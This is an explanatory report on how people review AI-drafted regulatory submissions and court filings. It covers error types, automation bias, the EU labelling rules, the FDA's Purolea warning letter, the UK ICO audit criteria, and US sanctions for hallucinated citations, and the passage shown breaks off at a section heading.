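# Adequate Human Review of AI-Generated Documents: Standards, Reviewer Training and Accountability

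## What is human review of AI output, and who does it?

In human review of AI output, a person examines what an AI system has produced and may correct, reject or approve it before anyone relies on it. Review matters most for formal submissions, which are documents that an organisation gives to a regulator, court or similar body that acts on their contents and can penalise errors in them. Drug companies, law firms and public agencies now draft such documents with large language models (AI systems that generate text), and most of them promise that a person has reviewed the result. But "reviewed" can mean anything from reading a draft for style to comparing every number in it with the original data.

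People in three roles handle an AI-generated document. The user has an AI system produce all or part of the draft. The in-house reviewer works for the same organisation and checks the draft before submission. The receiving reviewer, who may be a regulator's assessor or a judge, examines the document after submission. A lawyer who practises alone may be both user and in-house reviewer. The sign-off is the recorded act by which a named person approves the document before it is submitted.

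### One document, from trial data to regulator

The clinical study report, in which a drug company tells a regulator how it ran a trial and what it found, shows how these roles fit together. The standard guideline is ICH's *Structure and Content of Clinical Study Reports* (1995), which regulators and industry from the European Union, Japan and the United States agreed on. Under this guideline, a report should have one integrated text with tables and figures, plus appendices that include the protocol (the plan of the trial) and listings of patient data. The report should contain enough individual data for a regulator to replicate the critical analyses.

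Once the last patient's data are in, the company locks the trial database against further changes. Statisticians generate the tables, figures and listings, and a medical writer turns them into text. Between 2008 and 2013, Hamilton (2014), in *Effective authoring of clinical study reports*, asked industry professionals for typical timings for a moderately complex late-stage trial with 200 to 400 patients. A first draft took about 17 working days on average, counted from the final tables. Going from the first draft to the final report took about 26 more, usually with two or three rounds of review, though answers ranged from 3 to 120 days.

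The in-house check usually consists of two jobs. Statisticians, clinicians and other specialists review the content, checking whether the interpretation is right and whether anything is missing. Quality-control staff compare the numbers and statements in the text with the source tables. A company that reports a "review" may mean either job or both. The ICH guideline provides a signature page for sign-off by the trial's principal or coordinating investigator, or by the company's responsible medical officer, depending on what the regulator requires.

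The report then goes to the receiving reviewer, whom Hamilton describes as a time-poor professional who often compares data across several applications. The reviewer can go back to the patient data in the appendices, but has to choose which parts of the report to check this way.

### What changes when an AI system writes the draft

The American company Merck, known as MSD outside the United States and Canada, now drafts these reports with a tool that includes language models. AI Verify Foundation's *MSD X Resaro* (2025), a case study of an outside test of the tool, describes the process. An author selects the trial's protocol and statistical tables. The software extracts the relevant data by fixed rules, applies prompts from an in-house library, and produces a 14-section draft, which authors then edit.

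Merck (2025) reports that generating a first draft can take as little as five minutes, and that the average time to produce a first draft that people have fully reviewed fell from 180 hours to 80. On these figures, people spend nearly all of the 80 hours on the work around generating the text. Merck also counted half as many errors in the drafts, across categories such as data, citations and terminology.

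Other companies report savings of a similar size. In *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025), Eser, Gozin and colleagues at the drug company Takeda and the software firm Weave timed a tool that drafts summaries of laboratory and animal studies for applications to begin testing a drug in people. The tool turned 61 study reports, totaling 18,870 pages, into a complete first draft in 3.7 hours. Experienced writers estimated that the same job would take about 100 hours by hand. *A Generative AI Suite for Real World Evidence Study Documentation* (2026), a conference abstract, reports a saving of 58.7 hours per use, based on a survey with 15 responses. Respondents scored the tools lower on scientific quality than on any other point, including speed and ease of use.

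The weeks a medical writer spent drafting also served as a first check of the data. The writer had to read a table to describe it, and might notice that it disagreed with another one. Merck lists resolving conflicting data and verifying results among the writer's traditional tasks. When software produces the text, this reading happens only if the user or the in-house reviewer does it deliberately.

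The prose of AI output gives reviewers little help in deciding where to look, because a language model's sentences are fluent whether or not they are correct. A human writer who has not understood a result often writes a clumsy or evasive sentence about it, and an experienced reader learns to stop there.

### The errors a reviewer has to find

An experienced regulatory writer graded the drafts for Eser and colleagues, and an expert panel then sorted the faults. Four of the examples below come from that work. The invented source illustrates the fabrication of protocol or table elements, a fault that the testers of Merck's tool looked for. The Takeda drafts came from a 2024 model, so they are a better guide to the kinds of error than to how often current systems make them.

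| Kind of error | Example | How a reviewer can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | The draft cites a results table that the statisticians never produced | Look for the source |
| Misread source | The draft and the study report give different times for the onset of an effect, 11 hours against 7 | Compare the value with the source |
| Wrong inference from a correct source | The draft claims that the effect varied with the dose, when the data show no such relationship | Redo the reasoning |
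| Omission | A study summary leaves out the number of subjects in each group | Start from the source, or from a list of required contents |
| Inconsistency between sections | One compound appears as a "GIPR agonist" in one place and a "GIP receptor analogue" in another | Read the sections side by side |

A reviewer who carefully checks references can still miss a wrong inference when the cited table exists and the draft copies its numbers correctly. Catching the error requires understanding what conclusions the numbers can support. A draft can also be inconsistent even if every sentence is true. For example, if it uses two names for one compound, an assessor could reasonably conclude that there were two compounds.

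AI errors are usually called hallucinations, meaning output that states something false or unsupported as fact, such as a court case that does not exist. This includes invented sources, misread sources and wrong inferences. Some definitions are broader, such as the one AI Verify Foundation records for the test of Merck's tool, which also covers leaving out critical information from the protocol or the tables. The narrower definition is more useful for planning a review because reviewers find false statements and omissions in different ways.

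### Why omissions are harder to find than false statements

Exponent (2026), a scientific consultancy, states that omissions are harder to find than hallucinations. A reviewer who compares each sentence of the draft with its source will eventually reach a false statement, but an omission leaves no sentence to compare. Some tools offer source traceability, which shows the reviewer the passage or data point each statement came from. This makes the comparison much faster but does not help the reviewer find omissions.

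To find an omission, the reviewer has to start from the source documents, or from a list of what the document must contain, and check whether each item is in the draft. This requires either a great deal of reading (18,870 pages in the Takeda case) or enough experience to know what the draft should include.

Eser and colleagues report correctness above 89% in every section of both applications they tested, but completeness of only 32% and 59% in the toxicology sections, which cover harmful effects. The drafts never included the dose-formulation analysis, although good laboratory practice requires this check on the preparations given to the animals. The paper reports no critical regulatory errors, even though its definition of a critical error gives the omission of this analysis as an example. So a low count of serious errors may partly reflect how the assessors classified the gaps.

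The test of Merck's tool had a related difficulty. Resaro, the testing firm, could not get the original protocol and tables, so its staff rebuilt the source information from the finished report and compared the generated paragraphs with that. This can expose a paragraph that contradicts a table elsewhere in the report. But if the report left out a fact entirely, the rebuilt source would have lacked it too, so the test could not have detected the omission, even though its definition of hallucination covered omissions.

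AI output can also omit something the user never thought to ask for. Exponent describes a drug manufacturer that had used generative AI to write its specifications and procedures. Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration found that the company had skipped process validation, the work of showing that a manufacturing process reliably gives the intended product. The company replied that its AI agent had never mentioned the requirement. A reviewer would have had to know the requirement already to catch the omission, because checking each sentence of the procedures for accuracy would not have revealed it.

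### Four levels of human involvement

Organisations often describe their safeguards by saying where a person stands in the process. A recent set of terms for this comes from the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the international body of securities regulators. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026), IOSCO issued the toolkit on 25 May 2026 as non-binding help for authorities that oversee financial firms. A bulletin on the legal news site Mondaq reproduces its four levels:

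- Human in control: the AI system cannot act on its output at all. A person uses the output or ignores it, at their discretion.
- Human in the loop: the system acts on an output only if a person approves it.
- Human on the loop: the system acts unless a person disapproves.
- Human out of the loop: the system acts without human involvement.

IOSCO had trading and investment firms in mind, but the terms also apply to documents. A human is in control when a medical writer picks usable passages out of an AI draft. A human is in the loop when the software files a report once a named officer has approved it. A human is on the loop when the software files each report at midnight unless somebody objects.

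Everyday usage is looser. Exponent applies "human in the loop" to any automated system that requires human involvement. Even Kris Nathanail, IOSCO's director for standards development, blurred "human in the loop" and "human in control" in an interview for IA talks AI's *IOSCO launch AI supervisory toolkit* (2026). Nathanail explained "human in control" as an arrangement in which nothing happens until a person acts, which fits the toolkit's definition of "human in the loop" at least as well. The strict sense, in which an AI output takes effect only after a person approves it, is the one worth keeping.

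Even in the strict sense, the levels describe only when a person acts, not how carefully that person looks. Suppose two companies use the same drafting tool. At one, reviewers spend 80 hours comparing the draft with the tables before an officer approves it. At the other, a manager scrolls through the draft for two minutes and approves it. Both companies have a human in the loop. Scrutiny can even be better at a lower level, if a person on the loop examines a sample of outputs thoroughly while a person in the loop approves everything unread.

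In the passages that Mondaq quotes, IOSCO treats the quality of oversight as a separate matter, asking whether the overseer has the necessary capabilities and knows the system's limitations, and whether there is enough accountability for the oversight. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, an article from the trade publication Risk.net, reports, citing executives of IOSCO and the Bank of England, that human oversight of individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. It describes an alternative in which firms assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process.

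### Automation bias

IOSCO also warns that human overseers may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, applies the idea to nuclear safety review, where AI tools may summarise long submissions and flag possible problems. The bias leads to errors of commission, in which the reviewer accepts a wrong output despite available contrary evidence, and errors of omission, in which the reviewer misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

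A reviewer commits an error of commission by accepting "11 hours" when the table open on the desk gives 7. A reviewer who stops looking for gaps because the software's completeness check raised no warning commits an error of omission. (This is different from an omission in the draft, which is the machine's error and often leads to the reviewer's.) The lack of a warning feels like evidence that nothing is wrong, but Stein points out that it may reflect only the limits of what the system can detect.

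Better tools are not a simple solution to this problem, because people who use a reliable system learn that checking seldom finds errors, and so they check less. In Stein's example, a review aid that is right 95% of the time may do the most harm after its users have learned this. Most of the research behind this comes from aviation and medicine, where people decide in seconds or minutes, and Stein concedes that direct evidence from nuclear regulatory review is limited. Document review is somewhat protected because there is more time, several people read the text, and reviewers have to write down their reasons.

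Having several reviewers protects a document only if each of them actually checks it. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to irregularities that the automation had failed to flag, and warns that each reviewer may assume someone else has verified the output. A clinical study report goes to the user, the content specialists, quality control and the signatory before it reaches an assessor. Any of them could take the others' approval as a sign that somebody has read the tables.

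## What do regulators count as adequate review?

A rule that requires human review without describing it can be met by either the 80-hour comparison with the tables or the two-minute scroll. Some regulators have begun to describe the review itself. The most explicit attempt is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which explain the Commission's interpretation of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has stated its expectations mainly in a warning letter to one manufacturer. The UK's data protection regulator has published audit criteria for the people who check automated decisions.

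### The EU's labelling duty and its exception

Article 50(4) applies to deployers, meaning people or organisations that use an AI system under their own authority for professional purposes. A deployer that publishes text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must disclose if AI generated or altered it. Employees who follow the organisation's instructions do not count as separate deployers, so the duty falls on the newspaper or company, not the employee who typed the prompt. The Commission's examples of texts that need a label include an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision, a weather service's storm warning on social media, and investor information in a listed company's reports.

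The deployer may leave the label off if the text has gone through human review or editorial control, and if a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility, meaning ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. (A separate exception covers uses that the law authorises for fighting crime.)

This makes review optional. A publisher may post an article that nobody has read, as long as it carries the label. Publishers can be fined for failing to label, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms). A poor review is a breach only if the publisher relies on it to leave the label off.

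The law firm Jones Walker, in *Label Me This* (2026), describes the exception as a way for publishers to avoid labelling by taking real responsibility for accuracy. Many publishers will probably want to use it. Jones Walker cites industry research that reportedly found substantially fewer clicks on adverts that disclosed the use of generative AI. If publishers expect readers to avoid labelled articles in the same way, they have a reason to call a cursory check a review.

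### What the reviewer has to do

The Commission defines human review as "the deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. This includes, at a minimum, checking the facts. The Commission gives academic peer review and professional validation chains as examples.

Under this definition, a designer who happens to notice a wrong date while laying out the page has not reviewed the text, because the examination was not deliberate. A copy-editor who improves the sentences without checking whether they are true has not examined the substance. A careful general reader lacks the relevant knowledge if the subject is, say, the side effects of a drug. The Commission names no particular qualification, so a deployer that relies on the exception should be able to explain why its reviewer was competent to judge that text.

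Editorial control is the alternative to human review. An editor-in-chief or someone in a similar role must have the authority to approve, change or reject the substance of the text, and must use that authority in practice. The editor bases the decision partly on whether the facts are right and the sources are trustworthy.

The Commission also lists what cannot count as adequate review: spell-checking, grammatical correction and other purely formal checks; automated review; quick approval without engaging with the substance; and the mere existence of an editorial policy. In one of its examples, an AI system writes articles, another AI system reviews and edits them, and a human editor does a superficial grammar check before publication. Those articles need a label, however good the reviewing system is.

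Some of the examples that pass the test are vaguer than the definition. The Commission accepts AI-generated public safety warnings that a public official has approved, but doesn't mention whether the official checked any facts. Since quick approval does not count, the official must presumably do more than click a button, but an agency in a hurry could easily read the example as allowing just that. The example of a listed company's sustainability report is more helpful because its reviewers are professionals in relevant functions, such as compliance.

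Fact-checking is the stated minimum, but it does little to find omissions. Examining the substance of a document arguably includes checking for what is missing, though the Commission does not say so explicitly.

### AI edits after sign-off

A deployer loses the labelling exception if an AI system makes a substantive change to the text after the review. Suppose a compliance officer checks and approves a sustainability report, and the communications team then has a language model shorten it for the website. The model might drop a qualification or merge two figures, and nobody with the relevant knowledge has read the published version. The shortened report needs either a label or another review.

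It is less clear how much AI can change after sign-off before the exception no longer applies. The Commission first refers to content that AI has modified, supplemented or reformulated after sign-off, which could cover almost any edit, and then to "substantive" interventions. The exception probably still applies after AI corrects a comma, but not after it rewrites a paragraph. It is safest to finish all AI editing before the review starts and to keep a copy of the approved version so that anyone can compare it with the published one.

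The Commission accepts an AI-supported translation of a human-written article if a person has reviewed the translation. This implies that a company's review of its English text, however careful, does not cover machine translations of that text.

### Which documents the EU test leaves out

A text counts as published if it is accessible to a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated readers. Professional correspondence and texts on a company's internal network do not qualify. As a further example, the Commission says the duty does not cover a consultant's AI-altered advice to a client on regulatory compliance.

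The same reasoning seems to exclude most formal submissions. A drug company sends its clinical study report to a regulator rather than the public, and a lawyer who files a brief answers to the court's own rules. A mistake in one of these documents may do more harm than one in a diet article, but Article 50(4) depends on who can read a text and what it is about, not on how much harm an error could do. If a listed company sends an AI-drafted report to its financial supervisor and later posts it for investors, the duty to label it begins when it is posted.

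Organisations can choose to apply the Commission's definition to formal submissions, but they are not required to. Even for published text, the guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The guidelines also took some months to become official. On 20 July 2026 the Commission approved only the content of a draft. The covering document, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), set the guidelines to apply only after formal adoption, once all the language versions were ready. The labelling duty itself took effect on 2 August. The Commission's web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now lists the guidelines as adopted, in more than 20 languages. Jones Walker reports that the Official Journal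 published them on 12 November, and the review passages the firm quotes match the July text.

### What the Code of Practice asks deployers to document

A deployer also needs some way to show that a review took place. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary code that independent experts drafted, deals with this in its fourth commitment for deployers. Media companies that already follow editorial standards under media law may keep their existing procedures. Every other deployer that signs the code commits to a written policy with at least two elements:

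- the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility
- an overview of the organisational measures and the staff that the deployer has allocated to make sure that adequate review happens before publication.

Signatories must also publish contact details for whoever holds editorial responsibility, unless these are already public. They do not have to document the review of each text, though they may record more about the nature of the review.

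According to the European Commission's web page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*, about 190 organisations, including both makers and deployers of AI systems, had signed the code by the end of July 2026. The Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states are represented, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Deployers that do not sign must show that their own measures are adequate. The Commission expects them to compare those measures with the code and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

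A publisher can follow the code and still be unable to show that it met the guidelines. Under the Commission's guidelines, the test is whether a competent person examined the substance of the particular text, and having an editorial policy is not enough. Under the code, signatories are asked to document little more than the policy and the people responsible for it. If a reader complains to the authorities that an unlabelled article is full of invented statistics, the publisher can produce its policy and the editor's name, but may have nothing to show that anyone checked the article.

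There is a reasonable case for the lighter requirement, since a form for every article would burden small publishers and people can fill in forms without reading anything. But a publisher that expects to be challenged would be wise to record who reviewed each text, which version they read and what they checked.

### The FDA's letter to Purolea

The FDA has assigned the review of AI-written documents to a specific department within the company. It did so in *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April 2026 to the manufacturer whose AI agent never mentioned process validation. Purolea, in Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic drugs, including products labelled for the relief of shingles and genital herpes. FDA investigators inspected the site in October 2025.

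The company told them that it used AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence) to help comply with FDA rules. It had used AI to create specifications (the limits a product has to meet), procedures, and master production or control records. These records are the standing instructions for making and checking a product, so a mistake in one can recur in every batch.

The FDA objected to the company's failure to review the documents, not to its use of AI to draft them. It cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), a general manufacturing rule under which the quality unit must approve or reject procedures and specifications. The FDA needed no special rule on AI, because the quality unit has this duty whether a chemist, a consultant or a language model wrote the draft.

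The FDA told Purolea to make sure that AI-generated documents are "accurate and actually compliant" with current good manufacturing practice, the US rules for making drugs. Compliance is a harder test than accuracy because a procedure can describe each of its steps correctly and still omit one that the law requires. The reviewer therefore has to check the draft against the regulation.

Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter. If it resumes and uses AI for compliance work, an authorised representative of its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". This includes advice as well as finished documents, so an AI agent's answer to "What does the FDA require of us?" would need clearance. Output of this kind seems to have misled the company.

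The letter has limits as a guide for other firms. It may not have been the first to involve AI in any way, despite the title of *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter*. Outsourced Pharma (2026) lists one sent to Exer Labs in February 2025 over the marketing of an AI-based device. According to Outsourced Pharma, the later letter is new because the FDA named AI as a source of compliance failures and gave it a separate heading.

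The facts were also extreme. Investigators found insects and filth in the facility, the company had released products without testing them for microbes, and the quality unit had not made sure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. Since Purolea seems not to have reviewed the AI documents at all, the FDA did not have to decide whether a quick review, or a review of only some of them, would have been enough. The quality unit was also neglecting its other duties, so its approval of the documents would have offered little protection.

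### How much review the FDA wants

Michael Davis, the acting director of the FDA's drug centre, later made the expectation somewhat stricter. In remarks reported by the trade publication Inside Health Policy and quoted in National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026), he called AI a legitimate aid but said that an "expert" from the quality unit must clear its output before anyone acts on it. The letter had asked only for an "authorized" representative, and a company can authorise anyone it likes. Davis's wording brings the FDA closer to the European Commission's requirement of relevant knowledge.

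Davis also said that the FDA would treat over-reliance on AI as a violation of the manufacturing rules, and described over-reliance as using AI in place of expert judgement, regulatory knowledge or quality oversight. This describes an attitude towards AI more than the amount of checking required. An expert could approve a 40-page procedure after a day of checking or after ten minutes, and neither the letter nor the quoted remarks specify which is acceptable.

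The National Law Review article suggests a "reasonable basis" standard, under which a company could review less if it had shown that its AI tool was reliable. That would preserve some of the time AI saves. Without such a standard, the article argues, staff in quality units have little reason to review less, because the FDA could hold them responsible for whatever they miss.

A standard that permits less review would encourage the automation bias that Stein expects from reliable tools. The proposal would work only if the company kept measuring how many errors its reviewers missed.

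### AI-drafted drug applications

Purolea's documents were for use in manufacturing, whereas clinical study reports and application summaries go to the FDA. The agency's main draft guidance on AI, published in January 2025, largely does not cover drafting these submissions. It covers AI that supports regulatory decisions about drugs and introduces a seven-step framework for assessing whether an AI model is credible enough for a defined use. *Practical considerations for using AI in analyzing clinical data*, an alert from the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that drafting help often counts as an "operational efficiency", which the guidance excludes. The firm still called the guidance a draft in spring 2026.

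Hogan Lovells's examples of lower-risk uses include writing background sections, cover letters, and executive summaries of clinical study reports that people prepared by traditional methods, as well as checking drafts for completeness or consistency. The risk is low only if qualified people critically review and edit the text and take ownership of it. At the other extreme, an AI system that interprets patient data and draws conclusions from it would face close scrutiny, and the firm advises companies to talk to the FDA early.

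A good deal of current practice lies between these two. Merck's tool, for example, drafts the report itself rather than summarizing one that people wrote. Even a tool that only writes prose can interpret data. In the Takeda test, the software falsely claimed a dose effect while writing a summary, and that claim was a scientific conclusion. Hogan Lovells concedes that the distinction can be hard to draw. If a reviewer lets a claim like that through, the company has made an AI-generated finding part of its application.

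For drafting, Hogan Lovells recommends a documented risk assessment for each use and a written policy on what the tool may do and what people must review. It also advises having subject experts verify and approve AI-generated content before it enters the company's regulated systems, and keeping the AI tool separate from the systems that hold the official records. This separation matters because of Part 11, the FDA's rules on electronic records. The firm considers it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to validate a general-purpose commercial language model in the traditional way, because the vendor keeps updating it and the same prompt can produce different text. The company then depends on the reviewer for assurance that it cannot get by testing the software. This is a law firm's advice about what would be defensible, not an FDA requirement.

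The EU's draft Annex 22, a proposed addition to its guide to good manufacturing practice, was stricter about generative AI. The July 2025 consultation text kept large language models out of critical manufacturing uses, those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For other uses it required a human in the loop, with qualified and trained staff responsible for making sure the output suited its purpose. If a company had tested a model less thoroughly because a person would make the final decision, it had to keep records of that person's part and might have to check every output. Under this draft, an AI-written drug specification like Purolea's might have been unacceptable even with careful review. An adopted version could differ on any of these points.

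### The UK's criteria for reviewers

The most detailed requirements for the reviewers themselves come from data protection. *Human review*, part of the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) criteria for auditing AI systems, covers AI decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. The law gives people rights against significant decisions of this kind that no human has meaningfully considered. The criteria are not specific to drafted documents, but much of what the ICO asks would also suit document review.

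Reviewers need appropriate qualifications, adequate training, and the authority and independence to challenge the system. The ICO wants job descriptions to include their reporting lines, expects them to be able to influence senior decisions, and asks for a manageable caseload. Neither the European Commission's definition of review nor the Purolea letter mentions workload, though it may determine whether reviewers check a document properly. A medical expert with one AI-drafted report to review can check it against the tables, but will probably read only the summaries before approving if six reports are due the same afternoon.

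The ICO also wants the organisation to test whether its human review works. A test plan should state the sample size, the selection method, the target accuracy rate and the tolerable level of error. Senior managers should see the results. The ICO thus asks the organisation to measure how many errors remain in the output, whereas the Commission describes what a reviewer must do with a text. An organisation could meet the Commission's requirement but fail the ICO's, for instance if conscientious experts kept missing the same kind of mistake.

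Organisations should keep a log of each case in which a reviewer overrides the system, with the reasons. For documents, the equivalent would be a record of the corrections that reviewers make to AI drafts. Such a log is useful but can be hard to interpret, because a reviewer who has corrected nothing in three months may have received excellent drafts or may have stopped checking them.

The ICO suggests, as an option, "mystery shopping" exercises that give reviewers deliberately misleading information to make sure their input is meaningful. In document review, the equivalent would be a seeded error, a known mistake that somebody places in a draft to test or train the reviewer.

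The ICO also asks for a way to re-review or overturn reviewers' decisions, in case a reviewer is unreliable. Document reviewers can introduce errors too, for example when an overconfident expert "corrects" a sentence that the AI system got right.

The table compares these requirements. The FDA row shows an existing legal duty as applied to one firm, the Hogan Lovells row is private advice, and the Annex 22 row is based on the consultation draft.

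| Source | Who reviews | What they review | How deeply | What record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, guidelines and code | People with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, or an editor who can reject the text | Unlabelled AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Examine the substance and at least check the facts; review again after a substantive AI edit | Under the code, the responsible person's details and an overview of measures and staff; no record of each review |
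| FDA, Purolea letter | An authorised representative of the quality unit (an expert, according to Davis) | Any AI output or recommendation used in manufacturing compliance | Make sure that documents are accurate and comply with the manufacturing rules | Clearance by the quality unit, in no prescribed form |
| Hogan Lovells, on FDA submissions | Experts in the subject | AI-drafted content, before it enters regulated systems | Verify, edit and approve | A risk assessment for each use and a written policy |
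| Draft Annex 22, July 2025 | Qualified and trained staff | Output of generative AI in non-critical manufacturing uses | Make sure that the output suits its purpose; possibly check every output | Records of the human part of the process, if the company tested the model less |
| ICO, audit criteria | Qualified, trained and independent reviewers with a manageable caseload | AI decisions about people | Follow a documented method and test samples against a target accuracy rate | A test plan, its results, and a log of overrides with reasons |

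## What must a lawyer check before filing an AI-assisted document?

Courts have ruled on failed reviews more often than any regulator has, and American judges now agree that a lawyer's main duty in checking a filing is to read every authority it cites. In the 2026 decisions below, judges objected to lawyers filing false material, not to their using AI.

### What a signature certifies

In US federal trial courts, the duty to check a filing comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. By filing a document, a lawyer certifies that its legal contentions rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. This certification is to the best of the lawyer's knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Rule 11 therefore does not require the lawyer to guarantee that everything is correct, and judges decide how much checking is reasonable.

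The federal appeals court for New York held in *Park v. Kim* (2024) that lawyers must at the very least read the authorities they rely on, as District Judge Failla explains in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*. Otherwise they cannot know whether a case exists or supports their argument.

The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Tennessee and three other states, put the duty more strictly in March 2026. Bush (2026) wrote for the court in *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tennessee* that no filing should contain a citation, from AI or any other source, that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified", quoting a 2025 California decision, *Noland v. Land of the Free*. The judges had found more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact in appeals over an incident at a town fireworks show. The duty would have been the same whether or not AI had produced them. LawNext's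 *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) points out that the court never found that AI was the source, and the lawyers refused to say.

A lawyer may delegate the drafting, but whoever signs must personally read the cases. In *United States v. Farris*, decided three weeks later, a lawyer had used CoCounsel, a specialist legal AI tool from Westlaw, according to LMICK's *Sixth Circuit Signals Zero Tolerance for AI Hallucinations in Appellate Practice*. He had left "staff" to supervise the output. The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* records that the court held this fell short of his obligations and replaced him as counsel. In the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), unlicensed law graduates wrote the legal arguments. The two lawyers responsible admitted that they did not normally vet the citations, which the judges called "an extraordinary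 confession".

### Three checks on every citation

According to the Ninth Circuit, the signer reads the cited authorities to make sure they are "real, properly attributed, and accurately represented". In practice, this means checking that each case exists, any quotation is accurate, and the case supports the point.

The reviewer has to match each citation's name, court, year and page to a real decision, and then read the decision. One brief in *Whiting* cited "Jones v. Hamilton Cnty." as a 2022 Sixth Circuit decision, with a volume and page number. A search for the name finds a real Sixth Circuit case, so a hurried reviewer might accept the citation. But that case dates from 2023, and the page number leads to an unfair competition dispute in another circuit. The brief used "Jones" for two points. The real *Jones* supports one of them, on how appeals judges review a penalty. The other was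 that people without lawyers are exempt from penalties under a particular statute, but the real *Jones* upheld penalties under that statute.

Judges distinguish invented citations from mistaken ones. *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog the Volokh Conspiracy, covers a New York case in which Magistrate Judge Gorenstein did not count a wrong page number or a wrong case name as a fabrication. He also did not count citations to real cases on the right topic whose holdings the lawyer had completely mischaracterised, though he called such citations grossly misleading. A court's count of "fabricated" citations can therefore be much lower than the number of bad ones.

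The reviewer has to find the exact words of each quotation in the cited decision. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Shows "Complete Disregard for His Ethical Obligations"* (2026) reports that a lawyer named Blackburn put quotation marks around words that did not match the cited cases seventeen times. He argued that every case was real and that the altered wording was paraphrase, "the ordinary work of legal argument". The magistrate judge was "deeply troubled" by this. The Ninth Circuit also did not excuse a quotation from a different real case, even though the cited case broadly supported the point.

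Blackburn also relied on a citation-checking tool to accuse his opponent of forty inaccurate quotations. The opponent said some of these accusations were themselves hallucinations. In one instance, the brief had quoted a case and cited a Supreme Court decision only because it had overridden part of that case. The tool searched for the quotation in the Supreme Court decision instead of the case quoted.

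Checking that a case supports the point it is cited for is the hardest part. The lawyers in *LNU* cited a real decision, *Singh v. Gonzales*, as recognising that minor translation errors are not grounds for disbelieving an asylum seeker. *Singh* was about a late request to reopen a case and did not discuss that question. Anyone reading the decision would have noticed the error within minutes, but a search for the citation would not have revealed it.

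The judges in *LNU* suggest that such inaccuracies may do more harm in the long run than invented cases, because lawyers and judges are less likely to notice them. They cite a study of two specialist legal research tools in 2024, which found hallucinations, counting both inaccuracies and inventions, in 17% of one tool's answers and 33% of the other's. Typical errors included presenting as a court's holding an argument that the court had rejected. The judges acknowledge that current tools may do better. They also concede that some inaccuracies are hard to distinguish from poor legal reasoning, so a court will probably penalise only the clear ones.

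The lawyer must check facts with the same care. A brief in *Whiting* complained that the trial judge had imposed penalties without warning, although the city had filed a motion asking for them. None of these checks will find a leading case that the draft omits, so the lawyer also has to research the question independently of the draft. Bush lists disregarding clear contrary authority among the kinds of misconduct that can make an appeal frivolous.

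Bush's court ordered the lawyers to produce a copy of every authority they cited, with the quoted passages highlighted, and to explain how they had checked the citations. A lawyer who reads each case before filing can assemble the same material while reading, and it would be good evidence of a review.

### Three rounds of AI review in Flycatcher

Steven Feldman represented Affable Avenue, one of several defendants in a trademark suit brought by a toy company. In June 2025 he filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the suit. Two days later Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, emailed him a list of errors. At least thirteen of the cases he cited did not exist, and eight real ones did not contain the words Feldman had quoted. When Judge Failla later remarked that a quarter of his cases were hallucinations, Feldman corrected the figure to 14 out of 60.

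Feldman testified that he had run some of the arguments through vLex, a research service with AI features, then put the brief through a citation checker called Paxton AI, and then "ran [it] through AI to check again". He could have used Westlaw or Lexis, the main subscription databases of case law, at a bar association library, but said he had not had time. He admitted that he had never fully checked the citations himself.

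Feldman also suggested that the automated checks had introduced the errors. Failla did not believe this, and concluded that he had generated the false citations with AI and never verified them. Since she found much of his account incoherent, the case is weak evidence of how well those tools work. But she wrote that even if every word were true, Feldman would have violated Rule 11 by submitting cases without reading them. The European Commission's guidelines likewise do not accept automated review as human review.

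Feldman then submitted two more documents with citation errors. His response to the judge's order to explain himself attributed a quotation to *Mata v. Avianca*, an earlier case about invented citations, but the words came from an article about that case. While waiting for the hearing, he submitted another brief citing a nonexistent case.

On 5 February 2026 Failla struck the motion filed by Feldman's client, Affable Avenue, and entered a default judgment, so Affable Avenue lost without a ruling on its defence. She called this an extraordinary step and based it largely on Feldman's persistence after repeated warnings. In October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs to MacMull, the lawyer who had reported the errors, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026). MacMull had asked for about $43,000, but Failla reduced the fees by 10%, mainly because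 Feldman practised alone and had limited means.

A Louisiana order of May 2026 concerned counsel who knew that a document contained errors, had an AI system correct them, and filed the result without reading it. A corrected version needs checking again, like any text that AI has edited after a review, because the system may have replaced one invented case with another.

### What determines the penalty

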